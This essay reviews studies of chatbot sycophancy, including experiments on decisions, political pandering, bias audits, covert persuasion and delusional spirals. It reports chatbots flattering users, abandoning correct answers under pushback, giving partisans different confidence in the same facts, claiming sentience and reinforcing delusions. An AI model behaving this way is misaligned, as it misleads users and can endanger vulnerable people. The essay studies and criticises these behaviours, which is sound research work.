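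*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Cheng, Lee and others, reports a later experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral chatbot. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to an agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blame and perspective-taking are different from feeling in the right or wanting to apologize, so the earlier result may well stand. But flattery may not explain the whole gap in the table.

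### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a list of 30 that economists and psychologists often use. The tasks included investing money, estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding whether to cooperate with a stranger. In 24 of the 30 tasks, real money depended on the choice or the answer.

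In one of them, Ruth has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. Whatever she sends doubles, but there is a 10% chance that it gets lost. Before deciding, she says whether she is leaning towards sending a substantial amount or little or nothing. The researchers then randomly assign her to decide straight away, talk to a default chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to a version they told to help her feel confident in her leaning and her reasons. Her first message to the chatbot normally states her leaning, which indicates what she would like to hear. Every participant went through all three conditions, on different tasks.

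The default chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning and 38% opposed it. In all 30 tasks, it agreed with users more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticized them.

Conlon and Schwardmann then compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 1.03 SD. After a conversation with the default chatbot, the gap was 0.22 SD smaller, a reduction of about a fifth, and both groups had moved by similar amounts. If the SD of what people sent were $1, those who leaned towards generosity would send $1.03 more than the others without a chatbot, and 81 cents more after talking to one.

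The estimates point towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even marginally significant divergence. Neither moral tasks nor tasks with no correct answer differed significantly from the others.

The 0.22 SD figure probably overstates how much people's thinking converged. Three of the tasks allowed only two choices, such as whether to vote for a policy. Someone who leans towards voting can only keep that choice or switch, so even random changes of mind narrow the gap between the two groups. When the researchers replaced these choices with how sure people were that one option was right for them, the overall convergence fell to 0.13 SD. Random changes cannot explain all of the convergence, because the default chatbot also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 SD on tasks with a correct answer.

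The more sycophantic version gave about 77 supporting arguments for every 23 opposing ones. With this version, the gap between the two groups was 0.03 SD smaller than with no chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra sycophancy therefore removed most of the convergence but did not leave people further apart than with no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% wrongly predicted that the default chatbot would make choices diverge. Many of those who predicted convergence thought that flattery would backfire by making people suspicious. If so, the more sycophantic version should have produced more convergence, but it produced less. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that the default chatbot would produce convergence and that the more sycophantic version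 would produce less of it. The survey may have encouraged pessimistic answers, though, because it explained sycophancy and asked about it before asking for predictions.

A biased adviser most likely brings people together because 38 opposing arguments out of 100 are still more than many people would think of by themselves. Suppose Ruth hadn't noticed the 10% chance of losing the money. A chatbot can praise her generosity, list two reasons for it and mention the risk in passing, and the risk may be the only thing she learns. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments or stated more facts. The length of the conversation made no difference, which counts against the idea that people just needed time to think. These correlations support the explanation but don't prove it.

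People also felt more confident after talking to the default chatbot, both on tasks with a correct answer and on matters of preference. Their views had hardened in the sense that they were more certain, even though their choices had moved towards the other side. This added confidence was in their final choice, which often differed slightly from the one they had planned. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that the two groups had become surer of their opposite leanings.

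### Why the results differ

| | Rathje and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Four political issues | Imagined and real quarrels | 30 decisions, most with money at stake |
| Agreeable chatbot | Told to validate the user | Made to endorse the user's actions | Default, plus a more sycophantic version |
| Main comparison | A chat about pets, or a disagreeable chatbot | A critical reply | No chat |
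| Outcome | Reported attitudes and certainty | How right people felt, and willingness to make amends | Final choices and confidence |
| Result | More extreme and more certain | More in the right, less willing to make amends | Choices converged with the default, and barely changed with the other version |

The choice of comparison can make a large difference to the result. In the political experiments, the agreeable chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 points and the disagreeable one lowered it by 2.28. If Rathje and colleagues had compared only these two, as Cheng and colleagues did, they would have found a gap of almost 5 points and might have attributed all of it to sycophancy. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a company choosing between two chatbot personalities needs to know how their effects differ, while someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot at all needs to know what would happen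 without one.

When Rathje and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann made chatbots more sycophantic, people moved towards their own side. On political issues, the default chatbot left extremity roughly unchanged, and the agreeable version raised it. On practical decisions, the default chatbot narrowed the gap, and the agreeable version returned it almost to where it had started. The default chatbot's effect probably depends on how much it can tell people that they don't already know. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control many times, but few have ever thought about how to divide a water supply between two growing seasons, another of the tasks.

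People may cling to their political views because they care about politics more than laboratory games. Conlon and Schwardmann say that chatbots could have stronger confirming effects on matters of identity, but their data provide only limited evidence on this. They found no less convergence on moral tasks, though giving $3 to a stranger is not a divisive moral issue. The task closest to Ruth's minimum wage example asked people to rate a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation, which is not a policy that any party campaigns on.

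The attitudes people report can also differ from the choices they make when money is at stake. Participants lost a bonus if they gave a bad answer about a tax bill, but people lose nothing by moving their answer on an attitude survey from 60 to 63. Having money at stake gives people a reason to listen when the chatbot mentions something inconvenient, whereas people arguing about abortion aren't paid to change their minds.

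The experiments conflict more seriously on whether people see through sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people who used AI at least once a week converged more than people who used it less, which they take as evidence that their participants allowed for some flattery. But participants in the political experiments thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often called them "objective" or "fair". Perhaps people discount a chatbot's praise for their savings plan more readily than its agreement with their politics, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

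The results conflict least on certainty. It rose when a chatbot agreed with people about politics, and confidence rose when a default chatbot advised them on decisions. In a newer experiment, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a chatbot. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions. Every group used a chatbot, so some of this rise may have come from spending a few minutes on the topic. But people's confidence fell in 14% of discussions with a version told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 4% of discussions with the default. That difference was uncertain after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

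The same experiment had only about 50 people per version, too few to settle how the chatbots affected opinions. People moved further from the neutral point in 28% of discussions with the default chatbot and 19% of those with the accuracy-first version, a gap that is only suggestive. For the two versions that Naveed and Fain had told to be sycophantic, the figures were 28% and 26%, about the same as the default.

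### Do people want more sycophancy?

If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, companies have a reason to make chatbots more agreeable, so future default versions may be less mild than the ones in these experiments.

In the political experiments, people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted agreeable chatbots more than critical ones, rated their replies 9% to 15% higher and were about 13% more inclined to use them again. But because the alternative was a critical chatbot, these results may show only that people dislike being criticized.

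In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people each chatted briefly with agreeable, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, unlabeled and in random order, and then said which they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the agreeable version. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

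Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite preference when they compared a default chatbot with an even more agreeable one. People rated the more agreeable version as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, knowing that this choice might count. The differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. But a strong appetite for more flattery would probably have shown up in roughly 10,000 conversations, so the results are good evidence against one.

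These findings are compatible if people want about as much agreement as default chatbots already give them. The neutral version in the experiment with 500 people was less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot, because the researchers had told it to present several perspectives without taking sides. Conlon and Schwardmann started with a default chatbot that was already sycophantic and made it more so.

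Naveed and Fain compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with an accuracy-first version and two versions with different levels of added sycophancy. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the default on any of the three.

We would expect this pattern if people's taste for agreement levels off near the default. But people may not have objected to the accuracy-first version's honesty. The instructions changed both how often the chatbot disagreed and how warmly it spoke, so a warmer version might have been just as accurate and better liked.

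The default chatbot was popular, but it was less accurate than the accuracy-first version when a user pushed back. In a separate test, the researchers asked each version factual questions and had a simulated user keep insisting on a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version still gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most sycophantic version. On ordinary questions without pushback, all four versions did about equally well. So a default chatbot may answer a neutral question correctly, then switch to a wrong answer if the user keeps arguing for it.

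Companies could still be making chatbots more agreeable for reasons not reflected in these ratings. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading products of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. But about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the default chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than its more agreeable version. Sycophancy showed no significant trend since 2024.

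This is somewhat reassuring about the past two years, but the researchers looked only at each model's first reply to questions about their 30 tasks. In about a quarter of cases, they found no argument for either side and counted the reply as balanced. A model could pass this test and still give in to a user who argues for ten minutes, or side with one who is upset about a quarrel.

Demand also depends on the topic. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants most wanted a chatbot's help on complicated tasks and tasks with a correct answer, where flattery is of little use. They wanted it less for moral tasks. The people who preferred the agreeable chatbot in the three-way choice had brought personal problems, and they valued feeling understood. Someone who has just fallen out with a sister may want much more agreement than someone who wants a tax estimate.

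A chatbot can change people's minds even if they don't like it. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to one of three kinds of chatbot before discussing an issue with other people online. The chatbot that opposed their view shifted their opinions the most, even though they trusted it less than the other two and thought it communicated worse.

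## Do everyday chatbots moderate political views or echo them?

Everyday chatbots partly echo political views and partly moderate them. When a user's political side is apparent, their answers tend to shift towards it, but are often milder than a committed partisan's views. The effect on people is less clear. In an experiment with 4,088 Americans, talking to a chatbot changed people's policy views but did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

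Most studies are audits of what chatbots write. They have reached opposite conclusions, partly because the auditors posed as very different users.

### The case for moderation

Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 analysis in the Financial Times is the best-known argument that chatbots moderate political views. It used tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, to test how chatbots shape political conversations.

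The organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes the method in a critical article for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, told half of them what to believe, based on the survey, and gave the other half no such instructions. The simulated users then discussed politics with each of the leading chatbots. To estimate a user's view after the conversation, Burn-Murdoch took a weighted average of the user's original opinion (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%).

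Suppose a simulated user rates a minimum wage increase at 90 out of 100, and the chatbot's answer is equivalent to a rating of 55. The user's new position is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 55 = 83.

Burn-Murdoch found that every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled people towards the centre-left, so most moved slightly left but those on the far left moved towards the middle. Grok pulled people towards the centre-right, moving most slightly right but the far right towards the middle. Hardliners on both sides became more moderate on average even when the chatbot knew their politics. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than among the general public.

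The weighted average guarantees that users move towards whatever the chatbot says, so anyone who hears an answer closer to the middle than their own view will count as having become more moderate. The 20% weight determines only how far they move. Rosen-Birch objects that the weight came from a study of chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people, so it may greatly exaggerate the influence of a default chatbot.

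The formula also does not account for agreement hardening beliefs. If a chatbot endorses Ruth's position of 60, the formula leaves her at 60. But when Rathje and colleagues told chatbots to validate people's politics, participants became more certain and almost 3 points more extreme. Burn-Murdoch's analysis is therefore good evidence about what chatbots say, but much weaker evidence about how it affects readers.

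A few weeks earlier, the philosopher Dan Williams's essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* had offered a theory of why chatbots might moderate political views. According to the news site Hvylya, Williams builds on Dylan Matthews's idea that language models bring people's senses of reality closer together, whereas social media pushed them apart.

Williams argues that social media gave a large audience to views that editors and experts used to keep out, while chatbots are a "technocratising force" that returns influence to experts. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the commercial part of the argument, which is that AI companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence. Partisan or false answers would make that product worse, and could also damage a company's reputation or get it sued.

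Williams also expects chatbots to persuade people better than human experts do. They can answer a person's exact question, they don't get tired of follow-up questions, and they don't talk down to anyone. But Hvylya reports that Williams expects an effect only "at the margin". Williams thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do much more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in how people get information.

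### Will advertising change the answers?

Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, reply to the Financial Times. They argue that the business model matters more than the technology. When advertisers fund a free product, the company earns more if people spend more time on it. People tend to come back to things that please them, so the company will gradually favour designs that validate users over designs that challenge them, even if nobody intends to polarize anyone.

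They think this already happened to social media. Facebook introduced its first engagement-based algorithm in 2009, and Twitter and YouTube later introduced similar ones. The platforms wanted users' attention, and polarization was a by-product.

Chatbots have started to carry advertising. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and by February hundreds of millions of people on the free tier could see them. Within six weeks, annualized ad revenue had passed $100 million. Google has told advertisers that it plans to bring ads to Gemini. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but Brady and Finkel see the danger in how the company designs the whole product.

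They also fairly point out that in the debunking experiments optimists often cite, researchers had told the chatbot to challenge people, and a company that wants people to stay longer has little reason to do the same.

The argument is a forecast that relies on two uncertain claims. The first is that engagement-based ranking polarized social media users. Hostile posts on X made people colder towards the other party, but replacing Facebook's algorithm with a chronological feed for three months changed neither users' feelings nor their positions. The second is that more flattery keeps people coming back. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were, if anything, slightly less keen to reuse the more sycophantic chatbot, and sycophancy in the models they tested had not risen since 2024. But advertising in ChatGPT is less than a year old, so it may be too early to see its effects.

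Williams agrees with Brady and Finkel that companies will do what is profitable, but they disagree about what users will give their money or attention to. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with legal research wants correct answers, while someone who chats for free in the evening may want company. A single firm could serve both, and its incentives might differ between its free and paid versions.

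### Simulated partisans

In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots opinionated statements and found that all five tended to agree, some more often than others.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested whether this happens over a whole conversation. They used a DeepSeek model to play five kinds of American, ranging from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic tone. The personas talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, without stating their ideology outright. The researchers ran 100 repetitions with the same instructions, because a chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer twice.

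The chatbots moved towards endorsing the persona's original view in 60–90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims. They pandered most to extreme and confrontational personas, often within a few messages. Sometimes they later encouraged political action that fitted the persona's views.

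These personas were unusually pushy. The researchers told them to debate the chatbot until they either converted it or decided that they never would. The chatbot therefore had many chances to concede, and it couldn't retract a concession once the conversation had ended. This is a good test of whether a determined partisan can win a chatbot over, but most people who ask about immigration are not trying to do that.

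A chatbot can also agree with a user without pandering. The mainstream liberal persona believed that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, and a chatbot that agrees may be right. The populist right-wing persona held some views that are hard to call false, such as that people have a right to question official medical claims. A chatbot could agree with that and still deny that vaccines cause autism. This may be one reason Burn-Murdoch's chatbots almost never endorsed conspiracy theories, while those in *AI Pandering* often gave in.

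The results on confidence are harder to excuse. If a chatbot sounds very sure of a factual claim when a liberal asks and doubtful when a conservative does, it misleads at least one of them about how strong the evidence is.

### Why the audits disagree

Researchers usually audit a chatbot for political bias by giving it a questionnaire without saying who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied only the asker's identity. They put questions from three political surveys to six models and collected 30,990 responses. They asked some questions with no introduction and began others by saying that the asker was a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat.

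All six models leaned left when the asker did not introduce themselves. On 500 questions that sharply divide the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models adapt to an imagined asker even when a question doesn't say who is asking. When asked to describe the person behind such a question, the models usually named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, 75% of the time they picked the one Democrats prefer. So an audit that finds a chatbot leans left may partly be measuring its sycophancy towards the auditor.

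These results help reconcile the finding that chatbots moderate users' views with the finding that they pander to them. On the Political Compass Test, which Törnberg and Schimmel score from −2 (left) to 2 (right), GPT-5 averaged about −1.07 by default and +0.47 for the conservative Republican. A hardliner at +1.5 would still get answers closer to the middle than their own views, as Burn-Murdoch found, while someone at +0.2 would get answers to their right. The chatbot would have shifted right for both users, but only the hardliner is likely to end up more moderate.

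Few people state their party at the start of a conversation, but a chatbot can pick up clues from earlier chats. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adapted its answers to political views that researchers had planted in its memory and custom instructions. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports preliminary results from a test with users' real chat histories. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections.

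Each participant's ChatGPT account answered the same election questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told which ones drew on memory. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's party. ChatGPT said how to vote in only 2 of the 576 answers to questions that asked for voting advice. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized, while sources and tone hardly differed.

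| Audit | Who talked to the chatbot | What the chatbot could learn about them | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-Murdoch | Simulated users, half with beliefs taken from a survey | In some tests, their politics | Nudged hardliners towards the centre |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Simulated partisans trying to win an argument | Their views, from several messages | Moved towards their view in 60–90% of conversations |
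| Törnberg and Schimmel | Researchers giving a questionnaire | One sentence stating their politics, or nothing | Moved far to the right for conservatives and a little to the left for progressives |
| Center for Information Technology Policy | 160 real users' accounts | Whatever was in their chat history | Moved 0.10 SD towards the user's party |

The Princeton audit is the closest to ordinary use, and it found a small effect that is easy to miss. Ruth might notice if a chatbot suddenly praised her party, but she can't see what it would have emphasized if someone else had asked. The audit may understate the effect for a user who keeps arguing, because it sent prewritten questions rather than holding a conversation.

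A user can also ask for a one-sided text. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test of six models before Sweden's 2026 election, covering 107 political issues and more than 148,000 texts. Most of the models often ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party. But they largely argued for or against a proposal when the researchers told them to.

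### When people discuss policy with a chatbot

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured people's beliefs before and after a conversation with a chatbot and judged the changes against those produced by deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the survey again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if chatbots change people's views in the same way, that is a reason to think the chatbots' influence is mostly benign.

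The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and AI chatbots. Each of the 4,088 participants rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. Three-quarters then discussed that topic for about ten minutes with one of six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers asked people to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner but did not tell the chatbot to persuade anyone. The remaining quarter chatted about travel.

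About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on those about chatbots, counting moves in either direction. Some of that movement is noise, because people don't always give the same rating twice. But the changes followed a pattern that chance wouldn't produce. The chatbots tended to shift support for a proposal in the same direction as a deliberative poll had. The chats about travel showed no such pattern.

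Unlike the deliberative polls, however, the chatbot conversations did not measurably reduce polarization. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was 0.03 points larger after the chatbot conversations. That second estimate is uncertain by roughly 0.2 points either way, so it is indistinguishable from no change, and a reduction as large as the polls' is unlikely.

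This is a problem for Burn-Murdoch's prediction. If the chatbots had given everyone the same answer and people had moved a fifth of the way towards it, the gap between the parties would have shrunk by a fifth, or 0.4 points from a starting gap of 2. Either real people moved less than the fifth assumed in the formula, or the chatbots gave Democrats and Republicans different answers.

People's ratings of the political proposals also became more spread out. Their standard deviation rose by 0.11 points, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues could not show that the spread grew more than it did among people who had chatted about travel, so the political conversations may not be the cause. They suggest that sycophancy may explain why the chatbots failed to depolarize people, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that people who talk to a chatbot don't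 meet their opponents in person. A chatbot can give Ruth the argument against a higher minimum wage, but in a deliberative poll she has to listen to Tom explain why it worries him, which can show her that a reasonable person believes the argument.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that people's views converged after talking to a default chatbot, but the tasks were mostly practical decisions, and the study compared people by their initial leaning rather than their party.

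### Reddit after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. It compares the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, and uses the same months a year earlier to allow for seasonal changes.

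Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by its vocabulary. Republicans in Congress, for example, prefer "death tax" to "estate tax". Relative to the previous year, liberal-leaning commenters moved 0.0030 to the left after ChatGPT's release, and conservative-leaning commenters moved 0.0026 to the right. Scores on the forum are so close together that, according to the researchers, this would push a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. The shift was about four times as large among people who seldom commented, and their writing also started to look more like AI text.

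But the published estimates imply that neither group changed much in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Liberal-leaning authors moved about 0.0001 to the left that winter, and conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0003 towards the centre. The supposed polarization comes almost entirely from the comparison year, when both groups moved 0.0029 towards the centre.

There is a statistical reason to expect that earlier movement even if nobody changed their mind. Wang and colleagues classed people as liberal or conservative using comments written between June and the start of December 2021, which includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Someone who happened to use a few Republican phrases that autumn would be classed as conservative, and their comments would seem to become more moderate in December, when they went back to writing as usual. This effect, called regression to the mean, would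 be strongest among people who seldom commented, because a few phrases can decide their average. It had largely faded by the autumn of 2022, so the lack of a similar shift that winter looks like polarization. The study is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT polarized people on the forum.

Wang and colleagues also found that replies that seemed AI-generated tended to match the slant of the post they answered, even when the person replying leaned the other way. They call this consistent with sycophancy, and the finding doesn't depend on the comparison with the previous year. But they could only guess from the writing style who had used ChatGPT. And because they scored vocabulary, a reply that repeats "death tax" to criticize the phrase would still count as conservative.

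Forum comments became less hostile after ChatGPT's release. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a fall in affective polarization, though people can write more politely without feeling warmer towards the other party. They suggest that ChatGPT's measured language made the forum more civil. But hostility fell about three times as much among frequent commenters, who showed few signs of using ChatGPT, as among occasional commenters, who seemed to use it more. Calmer AI replies may have calmed the frequent commenters, or something else that winter may have caused the drop.

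### Is the centre closer to the truth?

Burn-Murdoch describes chatbots as nudging people towards "more moderate and expert-aligned" positions, but an expert-aligned position isn't always moderate. On whether vaccines cause autism, experts are at one end of the scale, and the chatbots in the analysis were right not to take the middle position. There is also some evidence that chatbots leave people better informed about politics. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, they increased political knowledge about as much as a search engine did.

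Being moderate doesn't make a policy position correct, and chatbots may favor moderate positions partly because they are familiar. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed, but only about 34% of the time when the same trade-off was presented as a new proposal. If that holds for the minimum wage, a chatbot might defend a $15 minimum to Ruth if her state already has one and advise against it if her state doesn't, and it would sound moderate either way.

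Deliberative polls offer a way to judge a chatbot's influence by whether people changed their minds through a fair process, without requiring agreement on the right answer. But Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is perfectly neutral.

Hvylya reports that Williams compares chatbot companies to the institutions of experts that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble the facts for citizens and policymakers. Silicon Valley firms now do something similar for profit. Roper objects that this merely replaces newspaper owners with the owners of AI companies, who have even less interest in challenging the powerful.

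A chatbot's owners can shift its political centre, or try to. In the Swedish test, Grok differed from the other five models on migration, crime and gender, and one of the researchers, Moa Johansson, connects this to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. Governments also apply pressure. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes Donald Trump's campaign against "woke AI", and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have released studies meant to show that their models are not ideologically biased.

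So far, the choice of chatbot seems to matter less than this would suggest. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable difference in how the six models changed people's views, even though one was Grok. Their topics did not include immigration, where Grok stood out in Sweden. The similarity makes Ruth and Tom less likely to drift apart because they use different chatbots. But if all the models make the same mistake, asking a second one won't reveal it.

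## What happens over weeks of conversation?

In an eight-week experiment, a chatbot that quietly argued against people's views on an economic policy barely changed them. Yet some people have come out of long chatbot conversations convinced that they are prophets or that killers are on their way. Nobody knows how often chatbots cause such delusions. The experiment's small average effect doesn't rule such cases out, because a few people can change drastically without moving the average much.

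### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Most chatbot experiments last minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot in daily life. They built a service that worked much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

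For one group of 1,422 people, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's position on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. When a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two of this argument, at most once per conversation. If Ruth supported basic income and asked for help with her household budget, the reply might end with a remark about what the payments would cost taxpayers.

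The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. After eight weeks, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

| | Hidden arguments over eight weeks | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
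| Shift in support for paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument in one conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

On Ruth's 100-point scale, the hidden arguments would move her by about 1 point and the open one by about 12. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-percentage-point figure runs from 1.6 points against the intended direction to 3.7 points in it, so the true effect on support for the payment could be zero.

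### Why did repetition add so little?

The treated group saw very little repetition. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of their conversations, or roughly two per person in eight weeks, and 40% of the group never encountered it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's version of the service to give the chatbot more chances to raise it. Without these additions, the total would have been even lower.

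They had chosen basic income because it comes up easily. Conversations about immigration made up 0.3% of the total, and those about abortion 0.04%. Political topics also come up rarely with commercial chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

Even for people who received at least one hidden argument because of the instruction, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 SD, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity explains only part of the difference. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject, in which the chatbot can answer objections.

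The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't persuade people, because the difference was about one extra remark in two months, and the experiment can't show what fifty would do.

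Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had given the chatbot an opening within the previous 24 hours and 0.059 SD among those who had done so within the previous week. This pattern only suggests fading, because people who talk about money just before a survey may differ from those who don't. Still, the possible fading makes the comparison with the open conversation somewhat unfair, since the researchers measured that conversation's effect immediately.

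The researchers had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later, but cancelled because the hidden arguments had so little effect. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted. In a side test, the same service promoted the benefits of social media to people the researchers paid to discuss the subject. The effect was 0.168 SD at first and 0.101 SD three weeks later. If the effect of the open argument about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times that of the hidden ones.

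Adding more arguments to each conversation might not have worked either. Even with this mild version, the treated group was slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less keen to keep using it.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) had argued a week earlier that the persuasive power chatbots show in studies was not appearing in the real world. The experiment supports this for a company that covertly tries to steer its users. It is less informative about whether ordinary chatbots harden beliefs, because this chatbot always took the side opposite the user's, and the researchers measured people's positions rather than their certainty. A chatbot that agrees with its users doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up a topic, because users will raise the beliefs they care about.

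### People who spiral

Some people return to one belief for hours a day. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose relatives had reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person.

One of these people talked with a chatbot about new discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length in the voice of a prophet. Another came to believe that a chatbot was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Audience Intelligence recounts a case from a BBC investigation in which a Grok chatbot called Annie told a man that it was tracking a van full of killers who were on their way. He armed himself and waited for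 them.

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence. A delusion is therefore the most extreme form of hardening, in the sense of resistance to evidence.

Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages, and about 16% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. This fits the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated, in which agreement makes the user more certain and so invites more agreement. But Moore's team had no logs from ordinary users for comparison, and default chatbots also flatter people who are well. The team also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study can't show how often sycophantic conversations end in delusion.

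Often there were other possible causes as well. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic before. She had depression and anxiety, took a stimulant for ADHD, and had been awake for 36 hours when the episode began. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. The chatbot seemed to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which could make an episode worse without having started it.

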